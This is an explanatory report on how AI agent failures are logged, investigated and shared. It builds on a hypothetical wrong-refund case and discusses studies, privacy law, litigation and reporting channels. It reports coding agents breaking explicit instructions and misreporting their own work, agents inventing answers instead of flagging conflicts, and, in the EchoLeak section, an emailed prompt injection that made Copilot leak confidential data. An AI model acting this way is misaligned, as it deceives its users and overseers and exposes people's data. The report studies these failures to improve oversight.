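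Tom can't currently report the mistake about the toaster without admitting that he used an unapproved tool. The retailer could promise not to discipline employees for unapproved use if they report an AI failure promptly, much as other industries protect people who report their own errors. Tom could then hand over the conversation from his account, with the customer's message and the model's draft, which network tools probably haven't kept. The promise would have to exclude serious misconduct, such as deliberately selling customer data.

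None of these surveys tested whether such a promise works. Clear rules would be an easy first step. Channel Dive reports that 41% of TrustedTech's respondents lacked clear workplace guidance on AI. Tom might also be more willing to speak up if his manager did so first. Based on TrustedTech's figures, she is about twice as likely as he is to be using an unapproved tool.

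## What the logs reveal about failures, and what an investigator needs

Researchers have analysed thousands of traces of failed agent runs, but most of those runs were tests. The agents were answering research questions or fixing old software bugs, not handling refunds for real customers. These studies are good evidence of how agents go wrong and how hard it can be to find the cause even with a complete trace, but they don't measure how often the retailer's own agent pays the wrong person.

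### Traces of failed tests

The best-known study, MAST (Cemri and colleagues), examined why teams of cooperating agents fail. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recorded agents in a format based on OpenTelemetry and marked every span that contained an error. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looked in each failed run for the step from which the agent never recovered. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied real programming work instead.

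| Study | Amount of material | Origin | Main types of failure | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 1,642 traces | Benchmark tasks, with five multi-agent frameworks | 14 | Kappa of 0.88, on 15 traces |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 148 traces | Benchmark tasks in web research and bug fixing | Errors of reasoning, planning and execution, with about 20 subtypes | Reviewers changed about 5% of spans |
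| Barke and colleagues | 170 failed runs | Mostly benchmarks; 42 runs of an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud services | 9 | Kappa of 0.89, on 30 runs |
| Tang and colleagues | 20,574 sessions | Programmers' own work with coding agents | 7 | 78%, on 100 episodes |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as a perfect score, so 0.88 and 0.89 are very high. The TRAIL figure is weaker evidence because its reviewers apparently checked existing labels, and they would have left most spans unchanged anyway, since only 575 of the 1,987 contained an error.

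Deshpande and colleagues found 841 errors, almost six per trace. Nearly 42% were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions, while system errors such as timeouts were rare. This mix is partly a result of the study's design, because the researchers added output length limits and prompts that forced the agent to explore to the bug-fixing tasks to provoke errors.

They also tested whether language models could find the errors. The best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the type and the location right only 11% of the time, and three of the eight models could not process the longest traces. These scores are from May 2025 and are now outdated.

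Barke and colleagues had more success in February 2026 by giving the judge model a list of broken rules, with the evidence for each. Their software derives the rules from the descriptions of an agent's tools, and from the company's policy if there is one, and checks them at every step. On average, this method was 75% better than earlier ones at locating the decisive step. For Anna's refund, one such rule might be that the name on the order must match the customer's name, and the list would have shown that the agent broke it by choosing Alan's order.

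The alternative is for people to read the logs, which is slow. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 62.5 hours for 170 runs, or about 22 minutes each. At that speed, one person would need about nine working weeks to read a retailer's 1,000 failed runs.

The closest published match to the refund agent's case is probably a group of failures in Barke and colleagues' collection, from a simulated shop where an agent handles returns, exchanges and cancellations for customers played by a language model. The agent failed in 39 of 115 runs, but it ran on GPT-4o, so that rate is a poor guide to how often today's agents fail. A third of the failures happened because the customer had not given enough information. The agent ignored its instructions in about a fifth of them and misread a tool's output in another fifth. Anna's refund could belong to either of the last two groups, because the agent was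 supposed to confirm whose order it was and had both names in the search result.

In the other three groups of runs, misread tool output was the decisive failure in about a third of cases. But *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which classified 3,211 failed runs, lists this kind of mistake among the rarest. The two studies used different tasks and definitions, so a retailer would be unwise to apply either result to its own agent.

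The larger study gives a better idea of how many failures an investigator needs to examine. A random sample of 50 failed runs contained every broad category of failure and about 81% of the study's 26 detailed types. It took 500 runs to reach 95% of the detailed types and 2,000 to reach 99%. A medium-sized deployer could therefore learn the common ways its agent fails from a few months of its own logs, but it might never collect enough failures to see the rare ones.

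### Where a failure begins

Anna's refund went wrong in at least two places. In the first model call, the agent asked for kettle orders under "Reid" instead of under Anna's account, which made a mix-up possible. In the second, it chose Alan's order. An annotator who had to mark a single step as the error could defend marking either one.

Studies of longer runs have the same difficulty. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) reread 95 failed runs in full, including 88 from Who&When, a public collection in which people had already marked the decisive step. Wang, Wen and colleagues concluded that the fault had entered before the marked step in 37 of those 88 runs. Barke and colleagues would move the mark later in a run from the same collection. The agent recovered from the marked failure by trying a different tool, but it could no longer recover after it invented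 a file path.

These disagreements don't necessarily mean that the first annotators were careless, because the step where a fault enters, the step that decides the outcome and the last point at which the agent could have recovered may all be different. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) also found runs with several plausible failure points, and *LongRCA Bench* (2026) mentions a newer benchmark, MP-Bench, that accepts more than one answer. Accepting several answers seems better for a safety record, because each failure point suggests a different repair. In Anna's case, the repair could be to the search tool or to the payment code.

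Wang and colleagues found that faults tend to enter early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. If the retailer saved space by keeping only the last part of each long conversation, it would often delete the part where the failure began.

Longer runs are also harder to read. *TrajAudit* (2026) collected failed runs from four coding agents. These runs had nearly ten times as many steps as those in Who&When, and each step was 42% longer. Model judges could help with this volume, but they disagree too. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three judge models the final answers of multi-agent systems along with the correct answers, and the judges sometimes attributed the same failure to different causes. They did not have the traces, so their task was harder than the one an engineer at the retailer would face. Even so, if an investigator counts causes of failure by running one judge over conversations,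 the results may depend on which judge is used.

### Failures that look like success

About 75% of the failures in *MAESTRO* raised no error. The agents finished their work and returned answers that looked plausible but were unusable.

*MAESTRO* is a test suite, but there is some similar evidence from a working system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents eight weeks of incidents in one continuously running agent system. The system's silent failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. People found about 70% of them by looking at the output as a user would see it, while unit tests, which automatically check individual pieces of code, caught almost none. This is only one system, and other deployers may be quicker or slower to notice failures.

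The 60 days are still a problem for investigators, because most of the default retention periods for traces and API requests would have run out by then.

In nearly every incident, *When Errors Become Narratives* separates the fault that triggered the failure from whatever amplified it and whatever concealed it. A trace is often good evidence of the trigger, but whatever concealed the failure may be elsewhere, perhaps in the monitoring itself. In Anna's case, the judge model concealed it by giving the run full marks for helpfulness. The longest-lasting failures in the paper occurred between components, such as between the stored code and the version that was running. An engineer could read every span of such a run and find that each component had followed its own code.

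*AlphaEval* (2026) tested agents on tasks from business use and found other failures that coding benchmarks miss. One agent's financial analysis put the size of a market at $50 billion in one section and $80 billion two pages later. When a purchasing problem had no solution because its conditions conflicted, most agents invented a "best effort" answer instead of reporting the conflict. A buyer who acted on that answer might discover the mistake only when a supplier failed to deliver.

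### Logs of real programming work

Tang and colleagues had the largest collection of sessions from real work, and they got it without any company sharing its logs. Some programmers use tools that save their conversations with coding agents alongside their code, so the conversations are public if the code is. The researchers gathered 14,789 such sessions from GitHub and another 5,785 from developers who had opted in to a separate logging project.

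They then used GPT-5.4 to search each session for agent actions that the developer objected to. It found 29,896. A second check rejected almost half of these, leaving 16,118, and human reviewers judged about 93% of a sample of those to be genuine. In some of the rejected cases, GPT-5.4 had rated the agent's behaviour as bad but the developer hadn't minded it. In others, it had attributed a fault to the agent based on files that were not in the log. A deployer that counts failures with a single judge model could easily get a badly inflated number.

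The most common problem, in 38% of the episodes, was that the agent broke an explicit instruction. This was more common with agents that run from the command line (49%) than with those inside a code editor (32%). The agent misread what the developer wanted in 27% of the episodes, and in 23% it misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. (An episode could have more than one label.) An investigator therefore can't accept an agent's closing summary as evidence of what it did, and should compare it with the tool results.

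Tang and colleagues report that 90.5% of the episodes took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. That figure depends on the severity labels, which were the least reliable in the study. Two human experts agreed on severity 71% of the time, though they agreed even less often on the cause. GPT-5.4 matched the experts' final verdict on severity only 64% of the time.

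The logs also have a strong selection bias. They come from developers who were willing to publish their conversations, so they contain little of the private code that most companies write. A developer can also leave out a session that makes her look foolish or exposes a password. The study counted a failure only if the developer objected in the conversation, so it missed cases where she fixed the bad code herself without saying so or never noticed that it was bad. Anna's refund would count as a failure only if she went back to the same chat to complain.

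Social media posts are an even more selective source. Someone has to notice the failure, find it interesting enough to post about, and be free to do so, which the retailer's staff rarely would be. Posts might give early warning of a new kind of failure, but a rise in their number might only mean that more people were using agents or that the topic had become popular.

The public coding logs have a large advantage over posts because they include ordinary sessions where nothing went wrong. This let Tang and colleagues see that the overall rate of these failures fell over time, while broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them. But most of the older exports don't record which agent or model the developer used, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from better models and how much from different tools and users.

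### What companies have let researchers study

Academics who want to study agents inside companies mostly have to ask people about them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. They call access to production agents "a major bottleneck" and are now trying to arrange direct audits of deployed systems.

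The results suggest that agents at work are simpler than agents in research. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Findings about long benchmark runs may therefore not apply to the typical business agent, although the studies don't all count steps in the same way. 74% of the systems were evaluated mainly by human review, so some of the best evidence of failure is in the corrections that staff make, which a deployer may store separately from the traces or not at all. The sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts and companies that allow interviews, so teams whose agents failed badly are probably missing.

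Some companies do hand over data. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had publicly set a goal of doubling code changes per engineer. In return for not being named, the company gave the researchers anonymised records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes between January 2024 and April 2026. It took no part in the analysis or the writing, and none of its employees is an author.

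The company came close to its goal in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. The number of changes per human reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes. He and colleagues are cautious about attributing these results to AI, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them.

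These records are far better evidence than a survey, but they contain very little about what the agents did. The usage logs contain monthly totals for each developer, such as lines of AI-written code and money spent on tokens. They don't record which model anyone used. If an agent deleted a test database and a colleague restored it the same afternoon, the records would probably contain no sign of it.

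Companies may grant access more readily for research on productivity than for research on safety, and the published work is consistent with this. A second productivity study, cited by He and colleagues, covered 16,223 engineers at Microsoft. The nearest equivalent among the studies of failure is the analysis of 42 runs of the cloud-services agent by Barke and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft. Tang and colleagues had to rely on public and donated logs.

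But a handful of studies can't settle the matter, because nobody outside can count the requests that companies refused. Privacy could also be an innocent explanation, since a productivity study can work with totals, while a study of failures usually needs the text of the conversations, which is much more sensitive. A fair comparison would use safety data that also comes as totals. For example, the retailer could give a university the monthly number of refunds that its staff had to reverse, with separate figures for refunds by the agent and by people. If companies refused even that while sharing their productivity figures, the refusal would be hard to explain by privacy.

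### The evidence an investigation needs

*When Errors Become Narratives* could explain its incidents because it drew on full access to one system. Outside investigators have to request records, so they need to know which ones to ask for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still "nascent". Ezell and colleagues offer the most detailed list of records so far and sort the causes of incidents into three kinds.

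System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same between uses: its training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an ambiguous request, an unavailable tool or a web page with malicious text. Cognitive errors, the third kind, are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook or misunderstand information, choose badly or carry out a good choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues stress that this is a way of sorting behaviour and doesn't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

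A failure normally has more than one kind of cause. In Anna's case, the surname search was a system factor if the software company had built the tool that way. Another cause, a contextual factor, was that two customers called Reid had ordered the same kettle. The agent made a cognitive error when it chose the first order, but it is hard to say whether it overlooked Anna's order or misunderstood the result. The retailer can't retrain the model and the model's developer can't change the search tool, so it is useful to distinguish the causes that each company can fix.

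Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The table applies their list to the refund.

| Evidence | What it could settle | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, search results and outputs | Whether both orders reached the model | The retailer or its observability vendor; the model developer, for up to 30 days |
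| The model's reasoning | Whether there is any sign that it considered both orders | The model developer |
| Scaffolding code, instructions and a log of changes to them | Whether a recent update introduced the surname search | The system provider |
| Records of training and feedback | Whether training could have encouraged the model to accept the first result | The model developer |
| The exact model version and settings, with access to run them | Whether the mistake happens again | The trace, for the version; the developer or cloud host, for access |
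| The tool's documentation, and the state of the order database before and after | Whether the tool returned correct data | The system provider and the retailer |

No single company in the refund case has everything in the table, and the retailer, which would receive the complaint, has perhaps half of it.

An investigator needs to be able to run the system again many times, since the model might choose correctly on a single replay. If she ran Anna's request 200 times and the agent chose Alan's order in 14 of them, she would know that the fault recurs, at a rate of roughly 7% under those conditions. She could then change the search tool and repeat the test. To do this, she needs access to the same versions of the model and the scaffolding before the companies replace either.

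Ezell and colleagues don't expect companies to publish all this. A standard incident report would contain a redacted log, the versions involved and a basic description of the tools. Developers and deployers would keep the complete records for an initial period and show them to investigators on request. They would keep records longer for agents that handle money or have access to people's accounts, which would include most refund agents.

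Even complete records may not clearly explain a failure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users excessively. OpenAI had every record of the training, but its explanation was still tentative. It said that several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined. An investigator with only a retailer's traces would have seen that the chatbot was oddly agreeable but could not have found out why.

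### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues apply their scheme to EchoLeak, a weakness that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Many companies connect this assistant to their employees' email and documents, and a malicious email could cause it to reveal confidential information without the employee doing anything. The security researchers reported the weakness and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues call EchoLeak an incident, but it is a hazard in the OECD's terms because the published case is the security researchers' own demonstration.

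The public advisories are enough for a first analysis. Copilot's scaffolding stopped neither the harmful instructions coming in nor the confidential data going out. The context was a mailbox that outsiders could send email to. The cognitive error is uncertain, because the model may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or it may have recognised the text as foreign and followed it anyway. A better filter would help in both cases, but the second would be more worrying because teaching the model to recognise such text would not be enough.

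To decide between them, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's output and the model's written reasoning, which can be misleading. She would also need documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the repair to judge how much risk remained.

A company that suspected somebody had used the weakness against it before Microsoft's fix could search its own mail server for the email. Microsoft would have the intermediate prompts, the design of the filters and the record of what changed. The company could install the fix and test Copilot with a few emails of its own, but beyond that it would have to rely on Microsoft's assurance that the problem was gone.

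## Why companies do not share their logs

The retailer could send the trace of Anna's refund to a university or to other shops that use the same agent. Companies rarely do this, and most of their reasons are good. But some of the reasons apply only to the full trace, not to a short account of what went wrong.

### What a trace gives away

Besides Anna's and Alan's details, the trace contains the agent's instructions, which allow refunds of up to £100. Knowing that limit would help a fraudster. The software company wrote the instructions and may consider them a trade secret, in which case its contract probably forbids the retailer to share them. Trade secret law in the EU and the US protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so the software company has a reason to enforce the contract even if the instructions aren't worth much.

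Traces of other work can be far more sensitive. Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, lists material that employees should not upload to AI tools without express approval, including source code, board papers, personnel records, investigation notes and customer data. An approved agent that works with such material may leave copies of it in its traces.

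Companies can still let outsiders read confidential records under a contract, as the software company in the study by He and colleagues did in exchange for anonymity. But the contract may limit how researchers analyse the records. Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?* quotes a judge's terms for handling confidential documents in *Morgan v. V2X*, a civil case in Colorado. Nobody may put the documents into an AI tool unless a contract bars its provider from training on them and, with narrow exceptions, from disclosing them. Researchers often use language models to classify thousands of traces, so a similar clause in a research agreement would restrict which models they could use.

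### Reusing a log under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and the UK has a similar version. It covers personal data, not proprietary data as such, and it doesn't generally prohibit keeping personal data for 30 days. People sometimes exaggerate what it forbids. For example, Willing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that regulated companies could not accept 30-day retention because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR. Banks and law firms did have other grounds for objecting.

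Reusing the data is harder to justify. Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company that collected data for one purpose can't use it for an incompatible one. Anna gave the retailer her details so that it could deal with her kettle. The GDPR treats scientific research as a compatible purpose if there are suitable safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. A university study would therefore be easier to justify than a software company's use of the trace to improve its product. It is less clear whether safety work inside a company counts as scientific research.

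The retailer also needs a lawful basis, one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows the use of personal data. The realistic ones are consent and legitimate interests. Consent would mean asking thousands of customers, and those who refused might be the ones with the worst experiences. To rely on legitimate interests, the retailer would have to show that sharing the data was necessary for a legitimate aim and that customers' interests did not outweigh that aim. It could make a reasonable case for sharing a few coded traces in a secure research environment, but a much weaker one for publishing them.

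Data minimisation limits a company to the personal data it needs for its purpose. This is particularly awkward for safety research, because a researcher looking for failures that nobody has thought of yet cannot say which details she needs, as she could if she were studying a known failure such as refunds to the wrong customer. Minimisation also limits how long companies should keep data, as the lecturer Ryan Kriger points out in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*.

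An observability vendor has less freedom to share logs than the retailer. It normally handles the traces as a processor, so it must follow its clients' instructions and can't decide on its own to give their customers' messages to a university.

**Employees.** Traces can also show which employee approved a refund or corrected the agent. Regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer's use of such data, because refusing may have consequences. EU countries can add their own workplace rules. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say in introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A works council that agreed to tracing for debugging might object to an outside study that used the traces to compare how often individual employees missed the agent's mistakes.

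On top of the lawful basis, the GDPR requires a further justification for health data, such as explicit consent or research under a law that provides specific safeguards. Hospitals expect this, but the retailer might not. If Anna had written that the cracked kettle scalded her hand, her refund request would contain health data. In the US, HIPAA covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but not ordinary shops. One way a hospital can share records under HIPAA is by removing 18 types of identifier, which is much easier in a table than in a long conversation.

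Fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a cautious lawyer tends to refuse a request that offers the company nothing in return. But the GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous information, so the retailer could publish how many refunds its agent sent to the wrong customer each month without asking Anna or Alan.

### Logs as evidence in court

A log that records an AI failure can become evidence against the company that kept it. The best-known demand for AI logs comes from a copyright case in New York, in which The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI. In 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve content it would normally have deleted. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, randomly sampled from December 2022 to November 2024.

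The two orders covered different products, as OpenAI explained in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) and *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025).

| Product | Had to be preserved | In the 20 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team (now Business) | Yes | No |
| Ordinary API | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | No |
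| API with zero data retention (ZDR) | No | No |

If the refund agent had used OpenAI's ordinary API that summer, OpenAI would have had to keep Anna's complaint beyond the usual 30 days because of an unrelated lawsuit. The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, and the plaintiffs never received any API data. Tom's toaster conversation would have had less protection because he used a personal account. A similar conversation from 2023 could be among the 20 million conversations.

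District judge Sidney Stein upheld the disclosure order on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the plaintiffs had asked for 120 million logs before accepting OpenAI's proposal of 20 million. OpenAI then offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Stein held that the court did not have to choose the least burdensome method. He also accepted that conversations containing nothing from the newspapers' articles could be relevant, because OpenAI might use them in its defence.

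This reasoning could matter to deployers. If a customer sued the retailer over a wrong refund and the retailer argued that its agent rarely made such mistakes, the customer's lawyers could ask for logs of thousands of ordinary runs to check that claim.

Outsiders might learn more from full traces than from single exchanges, but full traces also expose more private information. In a case brought by music publishers, Anthropic had to produce five million single exchanges, each a prompt with its answer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports OpenAI's argument that whole conversations expose more private information, much as eavesdropping on a full conversation reveals more than hearing five seconds of it.

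The court ordered OpenAI to produce a very large set of logs, but only the plaintiffs' lawyers and technical consultants could examine them, not safety researchers. The case shows that a company can prepare a large sample, remove identifying details and let outsiders examine it under strict controls, at least when a court orders it to.

Some companies may hope that legal privilege will keep AI records out of court. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) rejected a claim of privilege by an executive accused of fraud, who had used Claude to work out possible defences. The FBI had seized about 31 documents recording these conversations. Rakoff ruled that attorney–client privilege did not protect them, because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to third parties, and the executive had not acted on his lawyers' instructions. The separate protection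 for work prepared for litigation did not apply either. He left open whether the result would differ if a lawyer had directed the use of Claude.

Other courts have been more protective. In *Morgan v. V2X* and *Warner v. Gilbarco*, judges let people who represented themselves withhold material they had prepared for their lawsuits with AI, and rejected the idea that sending text to an AI company automatically gives up the right to withhold it. According to Mondaq's *Does Using AI Waive Attorney-Client Privilege?*, no court had ruled directly on privilege for enterprise AI tools as of September 2026.

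Legal privilege is unlikely to let the retailer withhold Anna's trace, because the trace is an ordinary business record that nobody made to get legal advice. Privilege matters more for any later investigation. If the retailer's lawyers commission one into the refund, the report may be privileged, and giving it to an outside body could waive that privilege. A company's lawyers may therefore forbid it to share a careful explanation of a failure, even though a court could still demand the underlying trace.

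Companies fear that sharing their logs could lead to lawsuits. A court could demand a log whether or not the company had shared it, but a customer who has never heard of a failure is unlikely to sue over it. A shared report could also prove that a company knew about a fault. If a retailer reported that its AI agent had paid the wrong customer, the report would look bad for the retailer if the agent did it again a month later. Gunderson Dettmer notes that companies' AI chats have already been quoted in court as direct evidence of knowledge and intent. Legal protection for those who report could reduce this risk.

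### Who pays for a report and who benefits

Suppose two retailers, North and South, use the same refund agent, and each has found a different fault in it. Sharing its finding costs each company £3,000 in staff time, legal review and expected damage to its reputation. Reading about the other company's fault saves it £10,000 in wrong refunds.

| | South shares | South stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **North shares** | North +£7,000; South +£7,000 | North −£3,000; South +£10,000 |
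| **North stays silent** | North +£10,000; South −£3,000 | Both £0 |

Whatever South does, North is £3,000 better off if it doesn't share. The same is true for South, so neither shares, and each misses out on the £7,000 it would have gained if both had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Adding more companies would increase the total loss without changing the incentive. With 100 retailers, one report could save the other 99 a total of £990,000, but the company that wrote it would still lose £3,000.

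The retailers could form a club in which only companies that share their own faults can read about the others'. If South shares, North now gains £7,000 by sharing and nothing by staying silent. If South stays silent, North still loses £3,000 by sharing. On average, North gains from sharing only if the chance that South will share is above 30%. The club could work once companies trust it, but it might never get started, and members could meet the requirement with trivial reports.

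The numbers are invented, and there is little real evidence about these costs. The closest evidence is about retention, where a company that keeps more records than its competitors can lose business. When the court ordered OpenAI to preserve API data, the programmer Simon Willison called this a massive competitive disadvantage because paying customers might switch to providers with firmer deletion promises. Axios reported that Anthropic had the same worry about its own 30-day rule, and Willing writes that the rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their internal use of Anthropic's models. Customers who object to storage would presumably object more strongly to sharing.

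Sharing can also create a security risk. If a fraudster has found the words that persuade the agent to pay, others could copy them from a published trace. This is a good reason to delay publication until the software company has fixed the fault, as researchers usually do with security weaknesses, but not to keep the failure secret permanently.

The retailer does have a selfish reason to tell the software company, because the company can repair the search tool. The software company could then warn its other customers without naming the retailer. But the warning would reveal a fault in its own product, so it may prefer to fix the tool quietly.

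### No format, no recipient and a closed ticket

A retailer that wanted to share Anna's case would have no agreed way to describe a wrong refund, its cause and its consequences. OpenTelemetry's conventions cover the technical fields of a trace, but not these. It is also unclear who should get the report. The software company, the model's developer, a regulator and a public incident database could each use part of it, so the retailer might have to write four versions.

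The engineer who finds the fault will probably think of it as a bug in the search tool, not an AI safety incident. She changes the tool to search by account, checks that it works and closes the ticket. If customer service repays Anna separately, the ticket may not record that money went to the wrong person.

These obstacles are the easiest to remove. A good ticket already records what happened, the cause and the repair, so adding the consequence and the model version might take ten minutes. Legal review would take much longer, especially the first time.

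### Reasons not to record at all

Most of these concerns can also lead a company to record less. OpenAI told ZDR customers that the preservation order did not affect their data because OpenAI had never stored it. A retailer's lawyer could reasonably conclude that the company should choose ZDR and also switch off content capture in its own traces. Data minimisation is another reason to record less.

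Lawsuits can also prompt developers to strengthen privacy protections. While fighting the demand for 20 million conversations, OpenAI said it was accelerating its work on privacy, with long-term plans for encryption that would make ChatGPT messages unreadable even to OpenAI. Such encryption would protect users from similar demands, but it would also reduce what anyone could learn from the conversations about how ChatGPT fails.

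Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant records, and Mondaq's *Is Your AI Chat History Discoverable?* advises employers to include AI prompts, outputs and activity logs. In the New York Times case, each side has accused the other of deleting evidence. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* alleges that the newspaper deleted evidence of its own extensive use of OpenAI's models. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* covers a July 2026 request for sanctions, in which the news organisations accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs. OpenAI denied violating a preservation order. A company that never recorded the conversations would be much harder to accuse, so the law may unintentionally reward companies that keep no logs.

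But those companies also lose evidence that could help them. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the sanctions could stop OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million chats. OpenAI had resisted handing over the full sample but was now fighting to be allowed to use it. Similarly, a retailer with complete traces could show that its agent paid the wrong customer only three times in 50,000 refunds. Without them, it would have to ask the court to accept that figure without proof.

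### A raw trace and a four-sentence report

Suppose the retailer shared only this:

> A customer service agent refunded £40 to the wrong customer. Its search tool looked up orders by surname and returned two matches, and the model chose the first without checking the name. The system raised no error. The company now searches by customer account.

A reader can't identify Anna or Alan from this, and it leaves out the agent's instructions and the £100 limit. Another shop could still use it to check its own search tool the same afternoon.

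| Reason for not sharing | Raw trace | Short report |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Often bars release without permission or strict controls | Usually manageable, if the report omits instructions and code |
| Privacy law | Bars release in many cases, unless the company has a lawful basis and safeguards | Rarely a problem, unless the case is so unusual that readers could identify someone |
| Legal exposure | Discourages release, and may discourage recording | Discourages release, since the report could serve as an admission |
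| Incentives | Cost to the sharer, with most of the benefit to others | The same, at a lower cost |
| Practical obstacles | Large files in incompatible formats | A few minutes of writing, but still no obvious recipient |

Shorter reports make sharing cheaper, but that alone doesn't make it profitable. If a report cost North £500 instead of £3,000, North would still do better by staying silent in the original game. In the club, however, North would gain from sharing if it thought there was more than a 5% chance that South would too, a far easier condition to meet.

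Readers of the short report also have to trust the retailer's engineer. If the cause was a model update that made the agent less reliable with names, a new search tool would hide the fault without removing it, and nobody outside the company could tell from the report's four sentences. The retailer could reduce the need for trust by keeping the trace and letting an investigator examine it in confidence, but it would have to decide to do this before the trace expired.

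## Voluntary incident reporting and the precedent of aviation

Once the retailer has written its four sentences about Anna's refund, it needs somewhere to send them. Several organisations collect reports of AI failures, but none designed its reporting channel for a shop whose agent paid the wrong customer. Aviation has worked on a similar problem for 50 years, and people who want a safety record for AI often cite it as the model.

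### Where a deployer can report today

| Channel | Who may submit | What a submitter provides | Who sees it | Reports from deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Any customer or user | A rating, a message to support, or details of a security weakness | The developer's staff | No published count |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | A published source about the event | Everyone | No separate count; most sources are press articles |
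| OECD monitor | Nobody needs to; software gathers news articles | Nothing | Everyone | Only those that reach the press |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone | The affected system, the attacker, how someone detected the attack | Approved members, in anonymised form | No published count |
| Sector security centre | Usually members | Signs of attacks, and weaknesses in software | Other members, sometimes the government | No published count |

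The model's developer is easy to contact, but it can fix a fault in the model without telling anyone. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of model developers, warns against confusing information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. A complaint could lead the developer to improve the model, which is a good response, but other businesses that use the model would still not know about the fault.

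The AI Incident Database is public, but each submission needs a published source. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) instructs submitters to supply the source's address, title, author, dates and full text. A company's own disclosure can serve as the source, so the retailer could post its four sentences on its website and submit the link. Editors would then have to decide whether a misdirected £40 is a harm or an ordinary inconvenience.

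The database's editors would probably reject the near miss in which a spending limit blocked a £4,000 refund. They accept a near miss only if something independent of the system prevented the harm, and a built-in safeguard that worked as designed usually doesn't count. They also normally exclude errors that stay inside testing or private drafting. These rules are sensible for a public archive of harms, but they leave out much of what only the logs contain.

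In 2024 the AI Incident Database held over 750 incidents, based on more than 3,000 third-party reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Its founder, McGregor, had hoped that companies and governments would add to the press coverage by collecting and sharing their own incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he writes that after eight years this has not happened in the way he hoped. He mainly blames companies' fear of creating evidence for lawsuits.

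The OECD's monitor, which also relies on the news, listed nearly 15,000 incidents and hazards in May 2026. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* is a template that governments can adopt. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, including a description of the incident. A retailer could use those seven as a ready-made format, but the framework doesn't collect reports, so the retailer would still need somewhere to send them.

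The incident-sharing scheme from MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, comes closer to what a deployer needs. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) explains that organisations can submit incidents privately and, in exchange, join the group that receives the anonymised data. This is much like the club that North and South could form. However, MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a format adapted from cybersecurity standards that includes information about the attacker, and there was no attacker in the case of Anna's refund.

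Sector security centres (information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs) have a similar limitation. Industries such as finance, healthcare and water have their own, and the retailer could join the one for retail and hospitality. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also accepts voluntary reports, and its playbook explains how partners can share AI-related security incidents and vulnerabilities (CISA, 2025). Any of these bodies might want to hear about a fraudster who had learned to persuade the agent to give refunds, but probably not about a model that misread a list.

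### The missing US centre and the expiring law

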